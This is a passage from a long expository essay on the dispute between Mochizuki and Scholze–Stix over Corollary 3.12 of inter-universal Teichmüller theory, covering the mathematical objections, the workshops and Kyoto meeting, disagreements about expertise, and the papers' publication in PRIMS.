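The inequality E ≥ 1.5h is a rearrangement of h ≤ E/1.5, the bound Mochizuki wants. It is trivial if one chooses E to be as large as the gap, but it would be a strong theorem if one first computed E from the ramification of the number field, without reference to h, and then proved that this much blurring is enough to close the loop. Mochizuki does compute E this way, and Dupuy and Hilado have checked that kind of computation by their own method. The disagreement is about whether the proof shows that an E of that size is enough. Scholze and Stix found nothing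 in it that shows this. They did not calculate the effect of the three indeterminacies and show that it falls short, and they introduce their remark about the blurring with "it seems to us".

### Mochizuki's reply that the loop is not in his proof

In *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTch)*, Mochizuki (2018) answered a May draft of the note. He accepted most of its arithmetic. He agreed that the degree of the Θ-pilot is the degree of the q-pilot multiplied by the average of the j², and that the natural unit does not give the Θ-pilot its usual degree. He pointed out four minor technical slips, none of which remains in the 16 July version.

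Mochizuki denies that his proof involves such a loop. He says the proof of Corollary 3.12 does not identify copies of the real numbers, require a diagram of them to commute, or insert factors of j² to make one commute. Instead, he says, the algorithm of Theorem 3.11 places versions of both pilots in one container with a single log-volume, so one can compare them without converting between scales.

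Mochizuki also objects that the draft does not mention log-shells, the indeterminacies or the word "multiradial". The July version mentions them in a single sentence that sketches the critical step, but Scholze and Stix do not work through the algorithm there either. Mochizuki is right that they refute a simplified version of his argument, and their case depends on the two being equivalent.

The container puts −h and −2.5h + E on the same scale, but that is no reason for the first to be no larger than the second. Mochizuki's reason is that the Θ-link matches the two pilots. On Scholze and Stix's reading, however, the link matches only two bare generators, which carry no information about degree.

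Mochizuki (2019), in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15–20, 2018*, illustrates what he sees as the misunderstanding with a simple example. Let A and B be positive numbers defined so that −2B = −A. Suppose one then proves the theorem −2B ≤ −2A + 1. Substituting −A for −2B gives −A ≤ −2A + 1, and so A ≤ 1. The definition corresponds to the Θ-link, the theorem to Theorem 3.11, and the conclusion to Corollary 3.12. According to Mochizuki, Scholze and Stix insist that one may as well take A = B. The definition then forces A = B = 0, contradicting the assumption that both are positive. He concludes that the contradiction comes from the added assumption and proves only that A and B are different.

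The reasoning is correct, and the model also clarifies the critics' position. If A = B, the theorem becomes −2A ≤ −2A + 1, which is true for every A. This is the triviality that Scholze and Stix found in Theorem 3.11. When A and B differ, the theorem has real content because it excludes values that the definition allows. For example, A = 4 and B = 2 satisfy the definition but would give −4 ≤ −7, which is false. Given the definition, however, the theorem is equivalent to the conclusion A ≤ 1. The model therefore shows how the corollary would follow from a theorem that already relates the two sides numerically, and the dispute is over whether Theorem 3.11 does that. Mochizuki reports that in Kyoto Scholze and Stix accepted the algorithms of Theorem 3.11 as valid and denied only that they have substantive content. He repeats this in later writings as though it were a concession, but it is one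 only if Theorem 3.11 relates the two sides as the model's theorem does.

### "And" and "or"

In *Essential Logical Structure of Inter-universal Teichmuller Theory*, Mochizuki (2021) recast his answer using the logical words "and" and "or". He argues that in the Θ-link two statements hold at once about a single object, and that removing the labels weakens the "and" to an "or".

The cube map from the toy model shows what he means. It glues 2 in the ‡ copy of the whole numbers to 8 in the † copy. Call the glued element g. With the labels, g is 8 in † *and* g is 2 in ‡. If we delete the labels, the statement becomes "g is 8 and g is 2", which is false. We can then say only that "g is 8 or g is 2", which is too weak to support an argument.

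The same contrast applies to heights. Suppose the degree of some object is exactly h and also lies between 2.5h − E and 2.5h + E. Then h is at least 2.5h − E, so h is at most E/1.5. If we know only that one statement or the other is true, we get no bound on h, because the first could be true by itself for any h. The blurring adds a long list of alternatives to the second statement (the object is this, or this, or this), but that does no harm as long as "and" still joins it to the first statement.

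This is logically sound, and it explains why Mochizuki regards the labels as indispensable. It also shows that he has to get from two statements about different rings, † and ‡, to two statements about the same ring, as the corollary requires. Replacing "g is 8 in †" with "g is 8 in ‡" gives a false statement, because g is 2 in ‡. Replacing it with "g is within some distance of 8 in ‡" gives a true one only if the distance is at least 6. So both statements can hold in ‡ only if the allowance for error is large enough, which is the question Scholze and Stix raised about the blurring.

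Mochizuki's paper refers to the "redundant copies school" without naming Scholze and Stix, and says that the only justification he and his contacts could find for the school's central identification was of the form "I don't see why not". Peter Woit, who writes a blog on physics and mathematics at Columbia University, took a quick look at the 65-page paper when it appeared. In *ABC is Still a Conjecture* (2021), he wrote that the technical part seemed to repeat the argument of the original papers without engaging with what Scholze had asked for, though he noted that he is not an expert.

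### Whether labels can change a result

In a public exchange on Woit's blog from 6 to 19 April 2020, Scholze (2020) had challenged Mochizuki's defenders to name one diagram in the papers that commutes when one keeps the copies of the fundamental group apart but not when one identifies them. A diagram of maps commutes when every route between two of its points gives the same result. He argued that such a diagram must exist if the copies matter.

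David Roberts, whose 2019 essay had already discussed the dispute, answered that whether objects are distinct copies is irrelevant. In his view, the distinction can have no mathematical effect in category theory, the part of mathematics that studies objects through the maps between them. The cube map, for example, sends each whole number x to x³, so 2 goes to 8. It can be defined with a single copy of the whole numbers, and doing so does not make 2 equal to 8. One would get x = x³ only by also declaring that the cube map is the identity.

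Roberts thought that the two sides meant different things by "identify". Scholze and Stix mean that two places in a diagram hold the same object, while the maps between them stay as they are. He suggested that Mochizuki hears a proposal to collapse the objects and maps into one. Roberts based this on examples in Mochizuki's report on the Kyoto meeting, including the perfection of a ring, which adds p-th roots by repeating the p-th power map endlessly. Mochizuki maintains that each step needs a new copy of the ring. In the standard definition, the same ring can be used at every step, since the maps record what happens. Scholze confirmed that the two sides had argued about this in Kyoto and had agreed to attribute it to different "psychological crutches" and look for a place in the theory where the choice would matter. He says they never reached one.

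In *Report on the Current Situation Surrounding Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUT)* (2025), Mochizuki continues to defend labels as ordinary practice. He writes that his labels are pairs of whole numbers marking positions in the grid of theaters, and that removing labels at will produces contradictions in any nontrivial theory. For instance, removing the distinction between 2 and 3 turns 1 + 2 = 3 into 1 + 3 = 3, but nobody would conclude that addition is inconsistent. He says there is likewise no logical relationship between IUT and the simplified version, and that no one has ever stated one precisely, let alone proved it.

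The arithmetic example does not answer Roberts's argument. The numbers 2 and 3 are different elements of one structure, and merging them destroys that structure. Scholze and Stix instead identify whole isomorphic structures, which is like treating †5 and ‡5 both as 5 and leaves every fact of addition unchanged.

But Roberts's argument does not answer everything Mochizuki says either, because IUT also discards structure, which can make a difference. The integers have no symmetry other than the identity if one keeps both addition and multiplication. If one forgets multiplication, changing the sign of every number is also a symmetry. A commenter in the exchange who signed as DL made the related point that a diagram that does not commute may do so after one passes to a coarser kind of object. Mochizuki's 2018 comments rely on a similar effect. He says that the grid of theaters as a whole has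 no symmetry that exchanges the columns on either side of a Θ-link, but that the part consisting only of groups does, and that the algorithms depend on that symmetry. He asked Scholze and Stix to say which half of this they deny.

Scholze replied to this argument that Mochizuki discards nothing by working with the groups of the curves. By Mochizuki's own theorem, every isomorphism of the groups comes from an isomorphism of the curves, so there are no additional symmetries to exploit. Kirti Joshi, who holds in *Report on Scholze Stix Mochizuki Controversy* that both sides err, had claimed in a preprint that different curves could share a group, but he withdrew the claim during the exchange. Dupuy objected that the theorem is open for general curves over p-adic fields, but another participant, W, pointed out that Mochizuki has proved it for the type of curves used in IUT.

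Different p-adic fields, however, can have isomorphic Galois groups. Scholze agreed that this might be interesting and that Mochizuki says his proof must use it. But he said that no such exotic isomorphism enters the argument, because Mochizuki neither constructs one nor cites a construction.

Two participants tried to meet the challenge directly. A commenter signing as UF proposed the log-link. The logarithm does not respect both addition and multiplication, so UF suggested that gluing the groups on its two sides by the obvious isomorphism would give the glued theaters two incompatible ring structures. In his 2018 comments, Mochizuki raises a related difficulty. He argues that anyone who treats the source and target of a log-link as the same must also treat the Θ-links leaving them as the same, although the Θ-link depends on a multiplication that the log-link turns into addition.

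Scholze answered that the logarithm does not respect the ring structure, whatever isomorphism one composes it with. The order of the links also matters, he said, but it matters equally with one copy of the numbers or several. One has to keep track of which maps fail to commute, and he saw no diagram in which an indeterminate isomorphism made them commute.

Dupuy offered an example involving Ind2, the indeterminacy that rearranges the units. A diagram whose two routes lead to the p-adic numbers π and π² does not commute, but it does once Ind2 is allowed to carry one to the other. Scholze thought the details were off. He added that indeterminacies will of course make some diagrams commute, but he wanted one that the proof uses, and nobody in the exchange produced one.

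Scholze also argued that if the copies are redundant, he saw no reason for the indeterminacy Ind2, and dropping it would make E smaller. For l = 5 this would tighten the bound h ≤ E/1.5, and he believed that the resulting form of the abc conjecture would be provably false. Mochizuki had told him in Kyoto that identifying all the copies would contradict the papers. Both sides can therefore accept the contradiction, but Scholze takes it as evidence that the theory is broken, while Mochizuki takes it as proof that the copies are not redundant.

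Dupuy thought that Ind1 and Ind2 do rather little, because they preserve each successive layer of the log-shell, and that the inequality depends on Ind3. He separately objected to Scholze's reasoning, arguing that an equivalence between two kinds of object does not make either of them useless. Algebraists, for example, routinely replace certain group schemes with equivalent objects called Dieudonné modules because they are easier to handle. Scholze accepted this but said that there must then be something one can do with the groups but not with the curves, and that in a week Mochizuki had not given a relevant example.

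### Where the Θ-values come back in

Midway through the exchange, Scholze wrote that passing from curves to groups and using infinitely many copies are both unnecessary, but that neither criticism by itself would make anything in the proof false. In his view, only the inconsistent matches between the real lines are an actual mistake. He had emphasized the unnecessary steps because he thought the machinery had no power. Without that emphasis, a reader might suppose that Mochizuki had built powerful machinery and made a mistake in applying it, in which case someone could finish the argument another way.

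A loop causes no inconsistency if the argument never uses one of its matches, so Scholze asked which of the six Mochizuki leaves out. Dupuy replied that it is the match on the Θ side, between the abstract Θ-pilot and the actual values q^(j²), and referred readers to his work with Hilado and to Mochizuki's responses. Scholze looked up the definition and objected that the Θ-link would then no longer link anything to the Θ-values. In the example with l = 5, leaving out this match removes the contradiction between 10 and 25, but also the only reason given so far for attaching 25 to the shared object. Scholze cited passages of IUT III in which Mochizuki connects the abstract pilot with the values, under the name "Θ-intertwining", and argued that the proof has to use this connection somewhere.

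In his answer, Dupuy gave the most specific account of the argument of any participant. He said there are two Θ-objects. The Θ-link matches one of them with the q-pilot, and Mochizuki uses anabelian geometry to reconstruct the other alongside the q-pilot, inside the same theater. The proof is supposed to relate the two objects up to the indeterminacies, and the values return through the reconstructed one. But Dupuy wrote that it was unclear to him how this works, and he thought the comparison between the blurred region for the Θ-pilot and the q-pilot was missing. He and others, including the mathematician Emmanuel Lepage, had been discussing it since 2017 and were "stumped", although Mochizuki and Hoshi had patiently tried to explain it to him. Scholze replied that he and Dupuy were pointing at the same problem.

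Theorem 3.11 does not obviously fill the gap. Scholze described part of it as an algorithm whose input is the symmetry group of a p-adic field and whose output includes a Θ-value of the elliptic curve. This is puzzling because the group contains no information about the curve. The explanation, which he says Mochizuki confirmed, is that Mochizuki fixes the curve at the start of the papers, so the algorithm can simply look up the value. Dupuy read the theorem as showing that when one uses a richer structure to place the Θ-values in the log-shells, the outcome does not depend, up to the indeterminacies, on which richer structure one used.

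He also observed that independence is easy to obtain, because the union of all possible images of the Θ-region under every rearrangement is automatically the same from both sides of the Θ-link. Nobody claims that this crude region gives any information about the discriminant of the curve. The corollary therefore requires a proof that the particular region Mochizuki constructs limits the size of the q-pilot, not just that both sides can describe it.

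According to Dupuy, Scholze and Stix proved that there is a contradiction if one may identify the Hodge theaters and if one assigns both pilots their usual degrees at the same time. The assumption about degrees amounts to the equation l(l + 1)/12 = 1, which for l = 5 becomes 2.5 = 1. Mochizuki denies making either assumption, and Dupuy could not find them in the papers, so Dupuy concluded that the note is not a reason to reject the proof. He added that, because of the omissions and ambiguities in the papers, Mochizuki has not written a proof in the traditional sense.

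Scholze partly conceded the first point. He wrote that the final step of the argument is so unclear that it seems impossible to fully justify where and how it breaks. But he still maintained that nothing like it could work. In 2021 he reviewed the published papers for zbMATH Open, a database of mathematical literature, and wrote that the argument given for Corollary 3.12 is not a proof. He described a point in the argument where one can no longer tell whether an object refers to the q-values or the Θ-values.

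### What each side would have to produce

Mochizuki or a supporter could answer Scholze's challenge with a single diagram from the proof of Corollary 3.12. The diagram would have to commute when one relates the copies by indeterminate isomorphisms, but not when one identifies them by the obvious ones. The inequality would also have to depend on the diagram, since otherwise the example would show only that the copies are sometimes useful.

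That would rebut the claim that the copies are redundant, but it would not by itself prove the corollary. A proof also requires the comparison Dupuy could not find. In the example with l = 5, this means starting from the q-pilot, which has degree h, and deriving inside one ring structure that its log-volume is at most −2.5h + E, where E is computed without reference to h. The proof would have to specify what the Θ-link carries across each time it is used. W suggested writing the argument as a chain of explicit inequalities between real numbers, which would suit both sides, so that Scholze could dispute either a particular inequality or the step from the chain to the conclusion.

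Scholze and Stix could strengthen their case by defining their simplified theory completely and proving that every step in Mochizuki's derivation has a counterpart in it. Any derivation of a nontrivial bound in IUT would then give one in the simplified theory, where they have shown that none exists by this route. Mochizuki has asked for this since 2018, in part through questions about particular links, such as whether the Θ-link can still be defined when one identifies the two ends of a log-link. Scholze and Stix could also look for an elliptic curve that satisfies the conditions of the corollary but violates the inequality. Such a curve would refute the corollary, but there may be none if the abc conjecture is true, and its absence would not show whether the derivation is valid.

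A critic who finds an unexplained step does not have to prove that it cannot be explained, and both Scholze and Dupuy place the burden of proof on the author. *Mochizuki's corollary 3.12*, an entry in the online mathematics encyclopedia nLab, goes further and states that Scholze and Stix showed the proof to be incorrect. Dupuy thinks they did not, but he told the other participants in 2020 that he regards the inequality as a conjecture and IUT as a program for proving abc.

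## Why workshops, a week in Kyoto and years of written exchange brought no agreement

Several mathematicians got stuck at Corollary 3.12 years before Scholze and Stix wrote about it. The criticism stayed private for more than five years, while others tried to check the proof in the usual ways, by reading it, questioning its author and listening to lectures on it.

### The cost of reading

Many arithmetic geometers started reading the papers in 2012 and soon gave up. Conrad (2015), in *Notes on the Oxford IUT workshop by Brian Conrad*, reported that definitions followed one another quickly, in new terminology and without examples nearby. He wrote that Mochizuki discussed motivation more than most authors do, but that readers could not see what many of his analogies had to do with the proof. Other people wrote surveys, but most of the mathematicians Conrad spoke to found them as hard as the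 originals.

Going back to the earlier papers was discouraging too. Much of the motivation for Frobenioids comes from Mochizuki's Hodge–Arakelov theory, which the final argument doesn't use, so readers had to decide whether to learn a difficult theory only for background. A short note on Mochizuki's website explains how little of the general theory of Frobenioids the proof needs, but someone working alone might never find it. Conrad compared IUT with étale cohomology, a standard tool of algebraic geometry. Grothendieck preceded it with hundreds of pages of abstract theory, and later textbooks reached the main theorems without them, but nobody had yet written such a textbook for IUT.

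Readers also had no simple case to practise on. The theory requires special conditions that Frey's curves generally fail to meet over the rational numbers, so Mochizuki must first move to a much larger number field. Wiles's method, by contrast, gave striking results even for restricted classes of elliptic curves. When someone at Oxford asked Mochizuki by Skype whether a simpler version of IUT would give a weaker inequality, he said he knew of no such version and called his approach "all or nothing".

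Lectures by Mochizuki would have been the quickest remedy. He answered emails and talked to visitors in Kyoto but preferred not to travel, so anyone who wanted to hear the theory from him in person had to go there, and everyone else depended on intermediaries. Roberts suggests that cultural and geographic isolation may have put him at a disadvantage. Woit doubts the cultural part, since Mochizuki lived in the United States from the age of 5 to 25.

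### The Oxford and Kyoto workshops

The largest early attempt to explain IUT outside Japan took place in Oxford from 7 to 11 December 2015, with money from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Ivan Fesenko, Minhyong Kim and Kobi Kremnitzer organized it, and Fesenko found the speakers, according to *Oxford Workshop on IUT Theory of Shinichi Mochizuki* (2021). Wiles attended, as did Faltings, who had supervised Mochizuki's doctorate, and Stix, who lectured on one of Mochizuki's anabelian theorems. Conrad thought the workshop was meant to help experts with no stake in IUT find their way into it, not to judge the proof.

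The first three days covered work that predates IUT and went reasonably well. Kiran Kedlaya then explained how Mochizuki encodes the power of p dividing a curve's discriminant, up to a controlled error, in data built from symmetry groups. Conrad considered this the crucial point of the week. The remaining lectures covered the IUT papers, and everyone who did not already know the material got lost.

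The audience kept asking for examples. Speakers would introduce two isomorphic objects with different labels, and listeners wanted to see one interesting case in which this helped to bound a height. They did not get one, and the speakers eventually told them they had already seen examples. Listeners also asked why it matters that the Galois group of a p-adic field has symmetries that do not come from the field, and what would go wrong if one left out part of a Hodge theater. The questions put the lectures behind schedule, so the speakers went faster, and the audience understood even less.

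Scholze's 2020 challenge to name a diagram in the proof for which the separate copies matter was a sharper form of what people had asked in Oxford. Conrad stressed that the confusion had no bearing on whether the papers are correct. He praised Hoshi, who could immediately correct any speaker's mistake. He thought the organizers should have spent the last two days on how Kedlaya's construction could lead to any nontrivial bound.

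He was less patient with the lists, shown several times that week, of how many hours people had spent learning the theory or lecturing on it to one another. He wrote that nobody becomes convinced of a proof by counting hours. He said it was up to those who understood IUT to explain it better, and he did not think that waiting six months for another workshop would help.

That workshop took place at RIMS from 18 to 27 July 2016. RIMS's *Brief report on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016* lists 56 registrations. Fifteen of the participants had been at Oxford, and seven of the Oxford speakers spoke again. The organizers published warm comments from participants in RIMS's *Feedback on Inter-universal Teichmüller Theory Summit 2016*. Jamshid Derakshan called the work deep and beautiful and said he was reading it with pleasure. Such comments show that the workshop gave some people the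 encouragement missing in Oxford, but Derakshan was still reading the proof and had not yet checked it. Roberts reports complaints from people at several of the IUT conferences that the speakers crammed in too much and left experts no room for close questioning.

RIMS has continued to hold workshops, and one in March 2025 included talks for newcomers. Porowski lectured there on the logical structure of the theory, the subject the critics most want explained. According to RIMS's *Program & Schedule (IUT Summit 2025)*, the organizers provide videos only on request, to professional mathematicians and graduate students, who may show them to a few colleagues but not make them public.

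### Three emails about one proof

On 16 December 2017 the Japanese newspaper *Asahi Shimbun* reported that the RIMS journal was about to accept the papers. The journal replied that it had not yet accepted them, but by then many people believed it had. In *News about Mochizuki's claimed proof of abc*, T. Chow (2018) suspected that someone had relied too much on Google Translate. He added that the rumor had perhaps prompted number theorists to state publicly a criticism they had been sharing in private.

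The next day, the American number theorist Frank Calegari wrote a blog post titled "The ABC conjecture has (still) not been proved". The philosopher Aberdein (2022) quotes its main points in *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics*. Calegari feared that abc would become "a theorem in Kyoto but a conjecture everywhere else". He thought that acceptance by a journal would change little. In his view, someone has to be able to explain the argument, as well as attest that it is fine.

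Under the post, Scholze wrote that he had been saying since shortly after the papers came out that he could not follow the proof of Corollary 3.12 past a certain point. Conrad answered that after his notes on Oxford he had received unsolicited emails from three people he knew in distant parts of the world. Each had worked through the papers alone and had more or less understood them up to the proof of Corollary 3.12, where they got stuck.

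The emails are better evidence about the text than the workshops are, because the three readers worked separately and without a lecturer. The emails do not show that the step is false, and readers who get stuck are more likely than others to write to a known skeptic. But if unfamiliar vocabulary had been the obstacle, the three would probably have stopped in the first paper, and they got most of the way through the third.

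According to Slashdot's *Titans of Mathematics Clash Over Epic Proof of ABC Conjecture*, an excerpt from a 2018 *Quanta Magazine* article, Calegari explained that critics had been so reluctant to speak up because they could not point to a definite error. Conrad had assumed that the referees would make Mochizuki clarify the proof of the corollary. Roberts checked Mochizuki's log of changes to IUT III and found only a corrected misprint, a parenthesis deleted in November 2017. In January 2019, ten months after the Kyoto meeting, Mochizuki rewrote one step of the proof in eight parts over three and a half pages. Aberdein judges the published proof broadly unchanged.

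### Five days in Kyoto

Scholze emailed Mochizuki a question in May 2015 about the order of the links in the grid of theaters, but the short correspondence that followed did not satisfy him. The meeting of March 2018 was a far more serious attempt, and Mochizuki (2019) described how it worked in *Report on Discussions, Held During the Period March 15–20, 2018*.

Only Scholze, Stix, Mochizuki and Hoshi took part in the Kyoto meeting, and Hoshi missed one day. They met on a Thursday afternoon and then from 10 a.m. on Friday, Saturday, Monday and Tuesday, finishing between 5 and 6 p.m. each day. Excluding lunch breaks, they met for between 23 and 30 hours in total. They kept the meeting confidential until it was over. Mochizuki compares its form to negotiations between two teams. He and Hoshi explained the theory, mostly with Mochizuki standing at a whiteboard, and Scholze and Stix challenged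 the explanations from their seats.

The two sides agreed on more than one might expect. By Mochizuki's account, his visitors accepted the algorithms of Theorem 3.11. They also accepted that one can consistently forget where a mathematical object came from and then use labels to tell the old version from the new, but they thought that doing so achieves nothing in IUT.

Scholze and Stix described the discussions as "intense and constructive" but concluded that there was no proof. They noted where Mochizuki and Hoshi disagreed with them. Mochizuki, whose own report is more than 40 pages long, also thought the meeting had been worthwhile. To his knowledge, it was the first detailed mathematical discussion of a negative view of IUT. He wanted both sides to leave full written records so that later readers could judge them.

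But the two accounts differ on what the week was about. Scholze and Stix treat simplifying the theory as a preliminary step and locate the error in the mismatched scales of the real lines. Mochizuki lists nine themes, most of which concern the simplifications themselves: whether to keep labels, whether to allow a whole set of isomorphisms instead of just one, and whether to consider different ring structures at all. He thinks the simplifications are the error and cause the mismatch.

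One of the nine themes may explain how this happened. Mochizuki says that he and Hoshi sometimes told their visitors they were free to consider a modified version of the theory, but that it was unclear whether its essential content would survive. He believes that Scholze and Stix occasionally took this as an assurance that it would survive. In their note, Scholze and Stix write that he accepted some of the simplifications. Both statements could be sincere reports of the same conversation. No neutral person was in the room, so outsiders have only the two teams' accounts.

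The sides also disagree about whether they had enough time. Mochizuki writes that in his experience a week is never enough, and that real progress in understanding IUT, a theory of several hundred pages, takes months. He adds that the shortage of time became conspicuous on the last afternoon. He gave his answer about the blurring, on which the content of the corollary depends, only on the last day. Scholze regards his objection, which concerns a single inequality, as extremely basic. He wrote in 2020 that in a whole week Mochizuki could not convince him that any part of it was mistaken.

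### The written exchange

Afterwards the two sides argued in writing. Mochizuki complained that the May draft of the critics' note was vague in its doubts and questions and contained no rigorous proof of its negative claims. Both sides' texts became public in September 2018. Woit, who stresses that he is not an expert, wrote in *Scholze and Stix on the Mochizuki Proof* that Mochizuki did not seem to address the objection effectively. The long debate on Woit's blog followed in April 2020, and he then edited it into a single document because he thought it gave a very clear picture of the problems, as he wrote in *Why the Szpiro Conjecture is Still a Conjecture*. Scholze told *Nature* that month that his judgment had not changed, according to *Latest on abc*.

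Mochizuki responded to that debate in 2021, a year later, relying partly on someone else's reading of it. He wrote that a mathematician he was in contact with had studied the critics' blog posts intensively.

Mochizuki says that he has repeatedly offered Scholze and Stix further discussion by email, by video or in person, and that they have refused to respond.

Mochizuki's explanation for the failure is that Scholze and Stix are talking about a different theory. He writes that in Kyoto he was often tempted to agree that the theory they described was absurd and to add that it was not IUT. When he told colleagues what Scholze and Stix had said, they reacted with disbelief and sometimes laughter, and he found himself defending the critics' reasoning.

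### Who says they understand the proof

Supporters have given several figures, which count different things:

- Fesenko told *Quanta* by email in 2018 that between 12 and 18 mathematicians who had studied the proof in depth believed it.
- Mochizuki in 2019 cited another estimate by Fesenko, that people had verified IUT at least 30 times. This is a count of verifications, and one person can carry out several.
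- Mochizuki in 2021, in a passage Aberdein quotes, put the number who understand the theory well enough to make independent and definitive statements about it at "roughly on the order of 10".

Conrad remarked in 2017 that only people in "Mochizuki's orbit" had vouched for the proof. Roberts names Fesenko, Hoshi, Minamide, Mohamed Saïdi and Yamashita among the firm supporters. Hoshi is Mochizuki's colleague and joined him in the 2018 meeting. Hoshi, Fesenko and Minamide are Mochizuki's co-authors on the paper with explicit constants, Yamashita is a collaborator, and Aberdein describes Saïdi as an ally who often visits Kyoto. Fumiharu Kato, who wrote a popular book on IUT in Japanese, held regular seminars with Mochizuki.

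Their judgment still has value. Anyone who spends years on a theory will get to know its author, so some of these ties may have come from understanding the proof. But the ties limit how much the number of supporters can show. Ten people who learned a difficult step from the same teacher have not checked it ten times independently, because they are likely to overlook anything he overlooked.

Supporters reply that learning a new theory from its author is normal. Mochizuki compares the resistance to IUT with the resistance of algebraic geometers in the 1960s, who were used to older objects and found some of Grothendieck's unfamiliar. A commenter on *ABC is Still a Conjecture* added that very few people are experts in anabelian geometry, that Scholze is not one, and that specialists are not obliged to answer every objection from outside their field. Woit answered that Stix is an expert in anabelian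 geometry.

Two earlier cases lend some weight to the supporters' position. Louis de Branges wrote a 385-page manuscript proving the Bieberbach conjecture, a statement about functions of a complex variable, but the American mathematicians he sent it to had not managed to verify it. He then presented it over many sessions to seminars in Leningrad, where the participants verified the proof, corrected inessential errors, and distilled a relatively short argument for the crucial step. Michael Freedman's 1982 proof of the four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture was also notoriously hard to read, but his explanations in person were much clearer. A group of mathematicians eventually published a book that explains the argument in accessible terms.

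In both cases, though, other people could then explain the proof. After Leningrad, mathematicians who had never met de Branges could check a short argument. Conrad makes a similar point about Scholze's perfectoid spaces. He ran a year-long seminar on them and found their full foundations staggeringly long, but efficient surveys appeared very soon. Supporters of IUT have also written surveys, five by Mochizuki's count in 2025, but these have not had the same effect.

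Nor has study with the author always led to agreement, as the cases of Dupuy and the writer of the Reciprocity Project tutorial show.

### Deep disagreement or ordinary gap

Aberdein argues that the dispute is a "deep disagreement", a term from the philosopher Robert Fogelin. Some disputes last because one party is stubborn or confused, and an impartial onlooker could see this. In a deep disagreement both parties may be careful and unbiased, yet they cannot agree because they start from different principles. Aberdein uses four conditions drawn up by another philosopher, Michael Lynch, and finds that the case meets all of them:

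- **A common goal.** Both sides want to know whether the papers prove the abc conjecture.
- **Competing principles.** They disagree about who is an expert. Mochizuki's figure of about ten people excludes nearly all his critics, who do not accept that they are unqualified.
- **No arbiter.** Publication in a journal did not settle the matter. Aberdein thinks formalization could not do so either, because someone would first have to decide whether the simplified theory is the same as IUT.
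- **Circular justification.** Mochizuki appeals to his own expertise and that of his circle, and most other mathematicians appeal to Scholze's. Whose expertise counts is the point at issue.

He adds that there is no deadline for a decision and recommends patience. Mathematicians lose little by leaving the question open, so they have little incentive to resolve it quickly.

The alternative is that Mochizuki left a gap of a familiar kind and has not repaired it. Aberdein himself cites the philosopher Don Fallis, who distinguishes between leaving out steps one has worked through, never checking some steps, and leaving an inferential gap. An inferential gap is a mistake, since the conclusion does not follow in the way the author had in mind. Scholze claims that the proof of Corollary 3.12 has an inferential gap. If Mochizuki had only left out steps he had worked through, he could write them down.

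Several facts favor this simpler view. Careful readers keep getting stuck at the same proof, whereas incompatible concepts would probably cause trouble throughout the papers. Dupuy and Hilado stated the corollary in ordinary notation, so the vocabulary can be translated on at least one side of the disputed step. The comparison that Dupuy finds missing does not depend on Scholze and Stix's simplifications or on anyone's credentials.

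The condition about arbiters is also doubtful. Both sides accept that a proof must be a derivation whose steps a reader can check, and each accuses the other of failing to provide one. This shared principle would settle the matter if someone wrote the derivation down. Aberdein concedes that the relation between IUT and the simplified theory is a question of fact, and that the quarrel between Mochizuki and Scholze would become moot if someone found a different gap in the papers.

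Joshi (2025), in *Final Report on the Mochizuki-Scholze-Stix Controversy*, claims to have found such a defect. The proof compares quantities from many "arithmetic holomorphic structures", Mochizuki's term for the different ways in which addition and multiplication can fit together. Joshi says that Mochizuki never properly proves that more than one exists, which would be an ordinary kind of gap. He thinks Scholze and Stix noticed this problem and then wrongly argued that there cannot be more than one.

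Aberdein's account better explains why nobody has closed the gap. Once Mochizuki attributes an objection to the critic's lack of understanding, he sees each new objection as more evidence of this, and the critics have less and less reason to read his replies. The original question was about a step in a proof, and the later argument about who is competent to judge that step has made the question harder to answer.

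### Accountability, training and democratic principles

Mochizuki made that second argument at length in October 2025. James Douglas Boyd, who runs the website SciSci Research, had interviewed him for an article on the ideas behind IUT. In September 2025 Boyd published another article, in which he sided with Scholze and Stix and wrote that the grid of theaters contains a contradiction avoided only by using labels. Mochizuki called this a betrayal and "amateur journalism", and raised three non-mathematical objections before turning to the mathematics.

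Mochizuki quotes the European Mathematical Society's code of practice, which asks mathematicians to announce potential new theorems only when they believe they can provide full details in a timely manner. He points out that Scholze and Stix have not published their note in a peer-reviewed journal, and he repeats that they have not proved their simplified theory equivalent to his. He says that without such accountability, the validity of a theorem becomes a matter of social and political dynamics.

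Mochizuki is right that the equivalence is unproved, but the code applies at least as much to him, because he announced a theorem in 2012 and his critics have been asking for the full details of one step ever since.

Mochizuki notes that Boyd has a master's degree but no doctorate and no published research in the relevant mathematics. He makes a similar complaint about a professional mathematician who has written a series of preprints but who, Mochizuki says, has published nothing in the two fields that matter. He compares such writing to the "hallucinations" of chatbots. A reader who cannot follow the mathematics may reasonably take credentials into account, but this argument does not apply to Stix, who lectured in Oxford on Mochizuki's own work.

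The democratic principles he means are the rule of law, due process and the burden of proof. He believes Boyd had privately called the Scholze–Stix note absurd and then reversed himself, and he links such reversals to a growing disregard for these norms in "certain parts of the world". Of the three, the burden of proof has a clear meaning in mathematics, where it normally falls on the person who claims the theorem.

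Critics had already objected to this style of reply in 2021, when Mochizuki published his paper on "and" and "or". Woit wrote that its first two parts amounted to calling the most accomplished young mathematician in the field an ignorant incompetent and claiming that everyone Mochizuki had consulted agreed, and that he could hardly imagine a better way to put people off the technical part. Mochizuki gives mathematical arguments as well as rhetoric in both documents, but these exchanges have produced neither the diagram that Scholze asked for nor the comparison that Dupuy could not find.

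Akio Tamagawa, a RIMS professor who helped edit the papers, told the Japanese press in 2021 that the counterarguments had been exhausted and that the two sides might continue to disagree, according to a machine translation that a reader posted on Woit's blog. He hoped that young researchers would read the papers seriously and then improve and apply the theory.

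## Publication in a journal Mochizuki edited, and the prizes that followed

Tamagawa was one of the two editors who handled the papers at *Publications of the Research Institute for Mathematical Sciences* (PRIMS). Mathematicians at RIMS edit the quarterly, and the European Mathematical Society publishes it through EMS Press. Announcing the issue on IUT in *Two PRIMS special issues to be published in 2021*, Damialis (2020) pointed out that the journal has carried well-known work since 1965, including Mikio Sato's papers on holonomic quantum field theory and Morihiko Saito's theory of Hodge modules. RIMS still lists Mochizuki as editor-in-chief and Tamagawa as a member of the editorial board.

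### Refereeing from 2012 to 2020

Mochizuki says the refereeing took seven and a half years. The editors accepted the papers on 5 February 2020, so he must have submitted them around August 2012, the month he posted them online. The Oxford workshop and the week in Kyoto therefore took place while the papers were under review.

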